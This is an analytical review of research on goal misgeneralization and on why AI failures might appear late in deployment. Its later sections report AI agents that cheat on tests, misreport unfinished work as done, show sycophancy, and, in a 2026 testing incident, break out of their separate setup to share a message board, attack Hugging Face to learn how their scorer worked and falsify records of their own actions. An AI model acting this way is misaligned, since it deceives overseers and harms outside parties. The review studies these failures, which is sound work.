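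If distinguishing levels are too rare, one remedy is to find them and train on them more often, but developers may not know what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed using regret to find these levels. Regret is the gap between a policy's score on a level and the best score any policy could get there. In minimax-regret training, a second program, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse goes to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when the cheese is elsewhere. The adversary therefore keeps picking levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to look for it, even though nobody has told the adversary that the corner is the proxy.

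The adversary looks for mazes with high regret. If it looked only for low scores, it could fill the training set with unsolvable mazes, and the mouse would learn nothing from them. Selecting for high regret avoids this because regret in an unsolvable maze is zero.

The paper's second theorem gives this method a strong guarantee. In principle, a policy that can see the whole level can do as well as possible on every one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε however the adversary mixes the levels. The deployment mix is one of the mixes that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy is within ε of the best there too, whatever β is. (If the policy can see only part of the level, the bound is somewhat weaker.)

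Existing methods only approximate this. The researchers tried two. The simpler one stores and replays high-regret levels, but it can replay only levels that have already come up by chance. The other also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Both need an estimate of the best possible score on each level. The researchers used either the best score the agent had achieved on that level or the true maximum, computed with an algorithm that solves the maze. Computing the true maximum would rarely be possible outside a toy problem.

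In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. Level editing with the exact maximum score worked in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. But in the key game, level editing with the estimated maximum did worse than ordinary training. Because there were few chests, the agent rarely got a high score, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done and picked the wrong levels. When the original levels included no distinguishing ones (α = 0), replay had none to select, and editing helped only if an edit could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

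That last result matters most for scenarios about the economy. The guarantee covers only situations that the training environment can produce, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in those situations. An adversary could quickly expose the discount-seeking glove buyer in a simulated market where sellers set their own list prices, but never in one that copied list prices from old records. The researchers hope that more capable AI systems will make better adversaries that can invent rare situations as well as amplify them. This is plausible, but someone still has to build a simulator in which sellers can do what real sellers will do later.

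### Which goal wins a tie

When training leaves two goals tied, it still matters which one the system learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a second impossibility result, which covers training methods that may return any agent that is fully capable on the training distribution. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a very different one, such a method may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal outside that distribution. The result would not apply to a method that reliably favoured the intended goal among the tied ones.

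Real training methods favour some goals over others that fit the training equally well. Brown and Young's maze agents, which ranked unfamiliar objects consistently, were each trained to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. Nothing in training settled whether an agent should value redness or crosses. Across 276 pairings of objects, the agents generally favoured shape over colour, and crosses over any other shape. Earlier work had already found a preference for shape in the type of image-processing network they used.

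Earlier training also affected what an agent valued. If its second training goal shared a feature with its first, such as colour, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. Similarly, a system that learned to look for discounts in its first job might never fully learn to look at the price in a second job where discounts still help.

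Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training sequence alone. Their model used 57 fitted numbers for 298 agents, and when they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to account for fairly little of the variation. Each agent came from a single training run, and all had the same architecture.

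The researchers designed training to leave the choice open and did not build these preferences into the agents. The preferences were not strictly failures, because there was no intended goal for choosing between two unfamiliar objects. But they do suggest that when training doesn't distinguish between possible goals, the one an agent learns is not random, and that a developer who understood a network's biases could guess which proxies to test for.

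Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately trained the competing behaviours into language models. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice science questions. Alice answers correctly when the question carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B. Bob does the reverse. The questions under the two labels are identical. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time, and its accuracy was 40% under each label.

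The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. The model adopted the Alice character almost every time. Its accuracy rose to 63% under label A and fell to zero under label B, although it clearly knew enough to answer both. Training on B had the opposite effect. In a variant, the characters responded to the wrong label by giving the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, which requires knowing the correct answer. This variant is closer to goal misgeneralization as the term is used here, because the model uses its skill to do the wrong thing, whereas a refusal could be mistaken for caution.

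Two larger versions resemble problems that developers face. The first concerns task coverage. It used six labels and twenty built-in policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under exactly those three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and dropped to zero on the rest.

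The second concerns time, with years as the labels. Each of the three built-in policies answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. At first the model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Training on questions from 2025 moved it to the 2025 policy in 81% of cases, and further training on 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy in 96%. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. The researchers compare this to whack-a-mole. It would be a problem for a developer who relied on frequent retraining with recent data to keep up with a changing economy.

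That zero is easy to overinterpret, because all three policies already refused questions from 2027 before reinforcement learning began. The researchers built in that failure, but not the model's response to further training. Rewarding correct answers could have taught the model to answer questions whatever the label, but instead selected among the habits already present. Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions artificial and offer them as proof that such failures can exist. They designed the larger versions with deceptive models in mind, though they note that models without deceptive intentions might behave similarly.

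The paper also analyses ties mathematically, treating the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies whose weights are adjusted by training. The logarithm of each policy's weight, up to a constant shared by all the policies, rises at a rate equal to the policy's current weight times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The weights of policies with less than the maximum reward shrink towards zero. If two policies tie for the maximum, the one that started with more weight rises faster, so its lead grows, though more and more slowly as the worse policies disappear. In this idealized setting, ambiguous training favours whichever goal the system already leaned towards.

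### Language models and the letter A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school maths problems into four-option questions and used reinforcement learning to train language models from three families on 1,266 of them. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but "solve the problem" and "pick A" led to the same choice on every question, so α was zero and the rewards did not favour either goal. The test used 135 new questions with the options shuffled.

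Many of the models learned to pick A when the correct answer was always at A during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% of the test questions right after training on shuffled options. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, which is close to chance. In the same comparison, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and rarely used the shortcut, even though they received the same reward on the same questions.

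The model's written reasoning shows that at least some of these errors were not arithmetic mistakes. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly works out that one carton of juice costs 2 dollars more than another, which is option D, but then answers A. According to another language model used as a judge, Qwen2.5-3B reasoned its way to the right answer but chose a wrong option on 66% of the test questions. A stricter check, which only compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct one, gave 19%. Both rates were much lower for the same model after training on shuffled options, at 6% by the judge and zero by the stricter check.

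The habit spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology, logic and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B's rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. When asked to recommend a career, it picked earning money by killing people in 84% of samples if that was option A and in none if it was option B. Another 200 steps of training on shuffled options restored some models' performance on maths, but Qwen2.5-1.5B still picked the killing career in 70% of samples. These last tests are small, and the career test uses a single prompt, so the percentages indicate little more than the direction of the effect. The results still raise the concern that a model can look repaired on the data used to correct it while the fault remains elsewhere.

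Picking A probably had an advantage over solving the problems. A model that can solve four problems in five earns the reward for correctness on four-fifths of the questions by solving them and on all of them by picking A. The two strategies would earn the same reward only if the model could solve every problem. In the first two stages of training, the models also had to give a letter before any reasoning, when solving is hardest. This may partly explain why the larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, though it does not explain why Llama 3.1-8B adopted it. The same thing could happen to a purchasing system. If estimating the final cost of an order is hard and reading the discount is easy, choosing by discount could earn more reward than an imperfect attempt at the intended goal, even with accurate scoring.

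### Is the evidence weak?

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) draws on a literature review and interviews with six researchers who work on that risk. Hadshar judged the evidence strong for specification gaming and weak for goal misgeneralization. She wrote that distribution shift gives a reason to expect goal misgeneralization, because it is common and unsolved, but that the actual examples were few and open to interpretation.

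She had several reasons for this. All the examples were demonstrations, some with very crude differences between training and test, and she found no case of real-world harm. Researchers could observe only what a system did, so they could not show that it had learned a goal. It was also hard to tell goal misgeneralization from incompetence. She mentioned an image classifier that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of a malignant tumour. The classifier is good at spotting rulers, but a hospital would see only a bad diagnostic tool and would probably not use it.

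Later work provides a good answer to the objection that these failures reflect incompetence. Mishra and colleagues found that models wrote down the right number but chose the wrong letter. Barzdukas and colleagues used identical questions under both labels, so question difficulty could not explain the difference in accuracy. In the minimax-regret experiments, the mice scored well on the proxy goal while neglecting the cheese.

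The maze games partly answer the complaint about crude differences. Goal misgeneralization can persist when training includes some counterexamples, up to nearly a tenth of the levels in two cases, so it does not require a complete gap in the data. But a training set in which the answer is always A and a label that states the year are both as crude as anything Hadshar had in mind.

Progress on seeing inside systems has been modest. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that produces agents whose whole policy is a decision tree that a person can read. One agent solved a small lava-crossing task perfectly in training, but its tree showed that it had not learned to head for the goal. When the goal or the lava moved, it got stuck. An agent that gets stuck looks more incompetent than misdirected, so this is an awkward example of goal misgeneralization,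 and commercial systems are far less readable. To get round this problem, Hadshar suggests treating a capable system as misaligned for practical purposes if it behaves as though it had the wrong goal, whatever its internal workings. The definition from Shah and colleagues is consistent with this approach.

The definitions are also somewhat imprecise. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization partly by low reward on the intended goal but never specified how low. The constant C in the minimax-regret paper could serve as that threshold, but the paper doesn't settle what its value should be. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same system had misgeneralized if one thought hospitals overpaying by 2% was a serious failure and the other thought it was negligible.

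The objection about real-world harm still applies to all of this newer work, since every failure in it took place in an experiment. That should carry some weight, but less against the late scenario than against the general idea. Hadshar argued that systems with badly misgeneralized goals would often be visibly incompetent and so would not reach the market. But a system whose proxy agrees with the intended goal throughout training and early use could reach the market and leave no record of harm until the two diverged. Both sides would therefore predict roughly the lack of harm seen so far, so it is only weak evidence against the late scenario and does not support it either.

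She also suggested that the evidence might be weak because systems in 2023 were not goal-directed enough or could not reason abstractly enough. The 2026 experiments hardly test this, because they used toy agents and fairly small language models, and a rule for picking letters doesn't take much abstraction.

### What language models already know

There is a good argument that claim 1 is less likely to hold for language models than for mice in gridworld mazes. A gridworld agent starts with random parameters, so nothing marks either the cheese or the corner as what a person would want. A language model has already been trained on an enormous number of texts in which people explain what they want, complain about getting something else and mock those who take instructions too literally. If it is given the job of buying gloves at the lowest cost, it can distinguish a low price from a big discount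 before it buys anything. Training that looks ambiguous to an observer may therefore not be ambiguous for a model that starts with a strong lean towards the intended reading.

The mathematics of tied policies supports this up to a point. If the intended goal starts with more weight than the proxy and both earn the maximum reward, training will increase the lead. The impossibility result about indifferent training methods would also not apply, because a method that favours the intended goal is not indifferent. The larger Qwen2.5 models' resistance is consistent with the idea, though their greater skill at maths is a simpler explanation. In robotics, *GIFT* (2026) attempts something similar by design, tying a robot's learned reward to a person's high-level intent instead of to correlations in the training data.

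The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model that can identify what people intend will act on it. Qwen2.5-3B could identify the correct answer, but it picked A anyway because reinforcement learning had trained it to base its final choice on something other than correctness.

Reinforcement learning that rewards hacks can make a model misbehave in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent this by first training the model on synthetic documents that gave it a suitable belief. Tests of the model's behaviour suggested that it had adopted the belief, but the misbehaviour spread anyway. The same technique did steer later learning when it taught the model a new association instead of overriding an old one. An optimist could take some comfort from this, since it suggests that what a model learns in pretraining is hard to overwrite. However, the feedback in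 this experiment was flawed, so it is only indirect evidence about training with correct feedback.

Some evidence suggests that models also choose goals differently from people. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a task from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike. We can learn little from this about a model that has clear instructions. It is more relevant to an agent that has to choose its own intermediate goals over months of work. Because copies behave alike, if one chose a bad goal, the others probably would too.

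On balance, the optimistic argument is reason to think that a large language model is less likely to make the glove buyer's particular mistake if it has been told to minimize what the hospitals finally pay. The argument is weaker where long reinforcement learning rewards a proxy that is easier than the task, or where the two goals differ too subtly for anyone to have put the difference into the instructions. A fairly cheap experiment would help to show how much weaker. One could train a large model to buy from simulated sellers with honest list prices, score it accurately, and then let the sellers pad their prices. Repeating this with a few padded prices in training, and with instructions of varying clarity, would give a threshold for α in a model closer to a commercial system than the mouse is.

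## Judging whether training covers early deployment

A system with a proxy goal can fail late only if no one sees it cause serious harm in early deployment. The usual explanation for the lack of visible harm is that training covered the situations the system meets in that period. This claim can mean three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

### Exact coverage, near coverage and acceptable behaviour

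Exact coverage means that training contained the situations of early use. The glove-buying system would have it if the sellers, products and contracts of its first two years all appeared in the hospital group's old records, in about the same proportions. Near coverage means that training contained similar situations, such as orders from other sellers who set prices in the same way. A system may also behave acceptably in early use even though training contained nothing similar. Suppose the hospital group starts buying surgical masks for the first time. If mask makers happen not to inflate their list prices, a system that seeks discounts will buy masks well.

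A scenario in which failure appears late requires only acceptable behaviour early in deployment, whether that results from broad training, honest mask makers or a clerk who cancels the worst orders. Early use always differs from training, so to refute the scenario, a critic has to show that the differences cause visible misbehaviour during that early period.

The acceptable-behaviour version also explains the least. Exact coverage gives a reason to expect good conduct, because a system that does well on a large sample of situations will usually do about as well on more of the same. Without exact coverage, one has to observe the system to find out how it behaves. A scenario writer who relies on acceptable behaviour alone needs to explain why the system happens to behave well for years and then stops. An optimist can also argue that a system that keeps behaving well in unfamiliar situations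 has probably learned something close to the intended goal. That argument is fair if, in some of those situations, pursuing a different goal would have led to different behaviour. The mask example doesn't meet this condition, because the biggest discount and the lowest price went together there too.

Near coverage is hard to judge because "similar" has to mean similar in the respects that separate the two goals. An order from a seller who pads list prices looks almost the same as any other order. Someone who doesn't know what the proxy is can't be sure which differences matter.

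### Failures that appear because use is so large

A model can fail early in deployment even if training covers early deployment exactly. Suppose a model fails once in ten million uses. A developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If people then use the model a billion times a day, it fails about 100 times a day, although neither the model nor the world has changed. The developer would need about 30 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure before deployment.

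Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from small tests. They assumed that tests and use draw on the same mix of queries, which isolates the effect of scale from that of distribution shift. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. They therefore measured the probability p that a query would produce harm, rather than recording whether it did. For the riskiest queries, they found that as the number of queries n increases, the score −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

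For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest one in a hundred have at least a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest one in a thousand have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The developer may see no harmful answers in such a test. Between the two groups, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have about a 1-in-460 chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance.

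The researchers tried this on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, though a simpler statistical method gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

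A failure that first makes news after years of growing use may have occurred at the same rate per use all along. If hospitals' bad orders rise from 10 a year to 1,000 while total orders rise a hundredfold, there is no need to suppose that sellers have changed. Only a rising rate per order suggests that the market, the system or the way people use it has changed.

A system used at scale is also unlikely to get through the early period without errors. If one purchase in a thousand already involves a padded list price, a discount-seeking system that makes a million purchases will get about a thousand of them wrong. So the late scenario requires only that the early harms are small or scattered enough that nobody connects them. The forecasting method would help a developer find these early errors, but it wouldn't predict how often they will occur once sellers react, because it assumes that the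 mix of situations stays the same. Jones and colleagues note that even data from a trial release doesn't account for changes over time.

### Predicting behaviour from old conversations

The most direct way to compare tests with early use is to predict how often a model will misbehave, then release it and count how often it does. OpenAI has done this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI says its researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove that model's answer and have the new model write its own. They count the bad answers, then count again in real traffic after the release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers tested four models in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions before they knew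 the outcome.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions clearly beat the alternatives for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half. Models also showed signs of suspecting a test about as often in the simulated conversations as in real ones, which was not true of traditional tests. This matters because stakes are one of the ways in which use differs from training. For example, a real order for gloves costs money and a test order doesn't. The difference in stakes shouldn't affect the behaviour of a system that can't tell the two apart, but if the system can, good conduct in tests is weaker evidence of good conduct in use.

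These results suggest that a developer can build a test set that closely resembles the first months of ordinary use. But the conversations came from people using an older model. If a new model is so much better that people give it other kinds of work, earlier conversations won't include that work.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a much longer gap. The researchers took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that dates from April 2023 to May 2024, and had five recent OpenAI models write new final answers. An AI judge checked the answers for 19 kinds of undesirable behaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. For three of the models, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. That is a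 loose fit, but the rates themselves ranged over four orders of magnitude. The old conversations also triggered a behaviour peculiar to GPT-5.1, which had learned to run pointless web searches as if the search engine were a calculator.

So two or three years of calendar time seem to have changed little about how models fail in ordinary chat. A model can be made to fail because of the date, and Barzdukas and colleagues trained one to refuse questions labelled with later years, but no change that abrupt appears in this comparison.

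The kind of task mattered much more. Six of the 19 categories mainly concerned agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out many steps with little supervision. Prediction errors for these categories, which included lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work was complete, were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Nearly all predictions were within a factor of 11, so a few very large errors presumably account for most of the difference. The true difference may be larger, because the real traffic came from ChatGPT, which people use for agentic work far less than OpenAI's programming tool Codex.

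Both studies measure how well tests match use, but neither shows what was in the models' training. They also come from the company whose models they assess. The same kind of judge counted failures before and after release, so if it misses a fault in the test, it will probably miss it in real traffic too, and the two rates will agree. Accurate forecasts for 19 kinds of misbehaviour also don't help with kinds that nobody has thought to count.

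### The sycophancy rollback

OpenAI had this last problem a year earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a candid account of how the update came to be released.

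OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, had generally produced good results. A small number of users had tried the update in ordinary conversations and seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the release tests tracked. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made it clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

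This was a failure of measurement rather than coverage, or evaluation breakdown in Dewey's terms. The trial users were real people having real conversations, which is about as close to exact coverage as a developer can get. The bad behaviour occurred in the trial, but nobody recognised it as bad.

The sycophancy was also not goal misgeneralization. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. More training with the same rewards would probably not have made the model less sycophantic.

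OpenAI did report a change in the world, saying that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. An agreeable answer about a holiday plan does little damage, but the same agreeableness can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. The same fault can therefore do more harm when people use the model differently. OpenAI attributed the change in use to AI and society having "co-evolved", and it seems likely that people came to trust ChatGPT with private matters partly through using it.

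The most important fact for the late scenario is how quickly the fault was discovered. Use of the model revealed it within days, after tests had missed it, which is evidence against a long quiet period. But according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and any of them could see that the model was gushing. A hospital clerk who looks at a single order with a large discount sees nothing odd. Early use is good at exposing faults that are visible in one conversation, but much worse at exposing faults that show up only when someone compares thousands of cases.

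### Long tasks and work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in its April 2026 piece *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the faults of current agents are already easy to see. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on difficult projects that ran for a long time without supervision. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

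In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it while it was running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed, and in its summary the model described the leftover code as a way to stay compatible with earlier versions. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the restructuring, it said it had not. On some very hard tasks that no program could grade cleanly, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. Other copies of the model that he asked to review the work often accepted the misleading write-ups.

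Anthropic had given a much more favourable impression in its system cards, where developers report on a model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model so far on almost everything it could measure. Greenblatt thought the discrepancy came partly from his own unusual use of the models, and partly from Anthropic fitting its models too closely to its own metrics and its staff's experience. He thought these didn't fully explain it, and that commercial incentives might account for the rest. He guessed that Mythos Preview was somewhat better behaved than its predecessors, but noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to.

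An employee of an AI laboratory did not dispute these claims in their reply, but thought Greenblatt had neglected the good news. In the employee's view, current models do not scheme against their developers or secretly try to influence the world beyond their task, and they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked. He was less confident that no model works out what its graders want and tailors its behavior to them, and he suspected that some of OpenAI's models had done this moderately well.

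Other readers had seen the same faults in their own work. One said that several times a week Opus 4.6 would break something in a program and then claim that the failing test had already been failing. Another thought that people in large organisations hide mistakes and exaggerate their achievements for much the same reasons, and that it should be cheaper to correct an AI system than a workforce. Some also doubted whether these problems should be called misalignment, since a more capable model might simply do the work.

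Greenblatt gives few counts, and one researcher's projects are a poor sample of all use. Anthropic has an interest in good results. But the two accounts are compatible if models behave well on short tasks that are easy to check and worse on tasks near the limit of their ability. Greenblatt expects much less trouble for people who work closely with a model on typical programming. The larger prediction errors that Sheahan and Carroll found for agentic categories also fit this explanation. It is therefore reasonable to believe that models in 2026 behave acceptably in most chat and routine programming, but not to believe the same about long, unsupervised projects.

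Greenblatt mainly blames poor feedback. If graders can't tell finished work from work that looks finished, training rewards both, so on his account most of these faults are specification gaming. One of his observations may be closer to goal misgeneralization. Opus 4.5 often wrapped up a task just before it ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. In training, a model that exceeded this limit may have failed, so stopping in time was the right thing to do. In deployment, software can summarise the earlier text and let the model carry on, so stopping early abandons the job. Greenblatt offers this only as a possible cause. He also considers a training penalty for long answers, in which case the feedback would again be at fault.

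All this counts against the late scenario. AI systems can transform a market only if people let them run purchasing or lending for months at a time, which is long work that is hard to check. So the systems that could cause the decisive change are also the ones most likely to misbehave visibly before it.

However, the visible faults may be unrelated to the proxy. A hospital might catch its purchasing system skipping difficult orders and reporting them as done. The developer could fix this, and the repaired system would still pursue discounts. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the problems he described on work like his would be greatly reduced within a year, though he expected similar ones to persist where even experts struggle to judge the result. If he is right, early deployment may come to show few obvious faults because developers have fixed them, whether or not the system has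 the right goal.

### Agents in a setting of their own making

Training and deployment also differ in how many other AI agents are present. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool, but agents in an economy with many others will meet some that their developers never connected them to. An incident in July 2026 was an early example of what can happen, although it took place during internal testing.

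OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them ended up sharing an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release accounted for most of the activity.

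Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They soon got the correct answers illegitimately, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198.

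OpenAI said in its technical report that the message board had taken the models outside the distribution they typically trained on. It called the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. On this account, the models met conditions that training had not exactly covered, and their behaviour became unacceptable soon afterwards.

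The agents had also made the new setting themselves. An agent that arrived on the board's first evening saw some questions and requests for help, while one that arrived three days later found organised projects and other agents handing out assignments. One agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to attack an outside company's systems. It went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted a message telling it to go. On a small scale, the agents' activity caused a distribution shift for those that came later, much as use of a deployed system can.

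However, OpenAI's findings also indicate that training covered the July situation better than the company realised at the time. When its researchers reviewed earlier training runs, they found rare cases, starting in May, in which agents had improvised ways to communicate. The experimental model had done some of its training while an earlier unauthorised message board existed. Training had also taught the wrong lesson, because it rewarded agents for getting results by tampering with the systems around them. This behaviour became more common over the course of a run. These findings weaken the incident as evidence that training failed to cover deployment, but they strengthen the case that developers do not know exactly what their training covers.

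This history also favours reward-seeking over goal misgeneralization as the main explanation. A reward-seeking system pursues whatever it expects the grader to score highly. The agents thought constantly about the scorer, and kept working after they had the right answers because they expected the scorer to reject them. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions for the same reason. OpenAI saw little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers, which a deceptively aligned system would have more reason to do. Goal misgeneralization also requires correct feedback, and the feedback in training had rewarded similar cheating. Further training with the same scoring could easily have made the behaviour worse.

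Goal misgeneralization may still explain part of what happened. OpenAI believes that the improvised communication began as a generalization from legitimate teamwork, where cooperating with other agents had been useful and permitted. "Cooperate with any agent you meet" would then have been a proxy for "cooperate with your assigned team". Reward-seeking also doesn't easily explain why some agents put their own score at risk to gather information for the group, although some of them believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing and may have felt they had little to lose. Other agents refused to join in, so no single goal explains every agent's behavior.

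Whatever the explanation, an incident in testing is weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. When it later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, it found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. That figure is OpenAI's own, and METR did not set out to verify the company's claims. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they considered often unreliable.

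Even if the usual protections reduce misbehavior a hundredfold, some will still occur in large-scale use. For example, if one agent in ten misbehaved under the test conditions, one in a thousand might do so with those protections, which is a thousand cases in a million equally difficult tasks. The risk in early deployment therefore depends heavily on how often customers give agents tasks that can't be done, and how long they let the agents keep trying.

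## Modelling how deployed systems change their own environment

The third claim is that wide use of a system changes its environment so that the proxy no longer matches the intended goal, while the system remains capable. Researchers have produced this full combination in two small simulated worlds. For markets and other large settings, the evidence consists of a mathematical theory, a few simulations and some history, and most of it concerns only whether use changes the environment.

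### Running out of monsters

Shah and colleagues built Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into an agent carrying one, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is therefore to collect shields while monsters remain, and apples once the monsters are gone.

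The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so in a short episode an agent that always prefers shields does about as well as one that prefers them only when it is in danger. Later in a long episode, trained agents have often destroyed every monster. The agents trained on short episodes then kept collecting shields, quite skilfully, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100 steps had already seen boards without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

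This is a small example of a late failure. Training covered the early part of the episode exactly, and the agent did well there. But its success removed the monsters, whose presence had kept the proxy harmless.

The effect was only partial, though. The short-episode agents ended up between the two goals and still ate some apples. The harm was also mild, since fetching a spare shield only wastes time. The experiment shows that an AI system's success can destroy the conditions under which a proxy was safe, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in large systems. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to display the failure. The problem was also unusually easy to fix, because they could see the future without monsters by letting the episode run longer, whereas a developer can't see how the glove market will change over five years before releasing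 a purchasing system.

### Running out of trees

In Tree Gridworld, by the same researchers, an agent earns a point for each tree it fells on a board that starts with ten. Under the researchers' formula, the chance of a new tree growing at each step depends on how many are left: about 29% with nine trees, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. An agent that always spares the last tree therefore waits about a dozen steps on average for another, while one that fells it waits a million.

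The agent in this experiment learns continually, with no separate training period, in 256 copies of the world that are never reset. At first it moves more or less at random and rarely cuts down a tree, so most copies keep their ten trees. As it gets better at cutting them down, its reward rises and the number of trees drops. It keeps cutting even when only one to three trees are left, so most copies lose all their trees, and the agent gets almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learns to spare the last few trees, and both the forest and the reward recover. By the end, it mostly leaves the trees alone until at least seven are standing. In other runs, the researchers set the chance of regrowth to zero once all the trees were gone. The agent cut down every tree in those runs too, and none grew back.

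Shah and colleagues explain the collapse as goal misgeneralization. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at felling always increased its reward, so its experience was equally consistent with the goals "fell trees sustainably" and "fell trees as fast as possible". It encountered situations where the two goals called for different behaviour only once it was skilled enough to create them.

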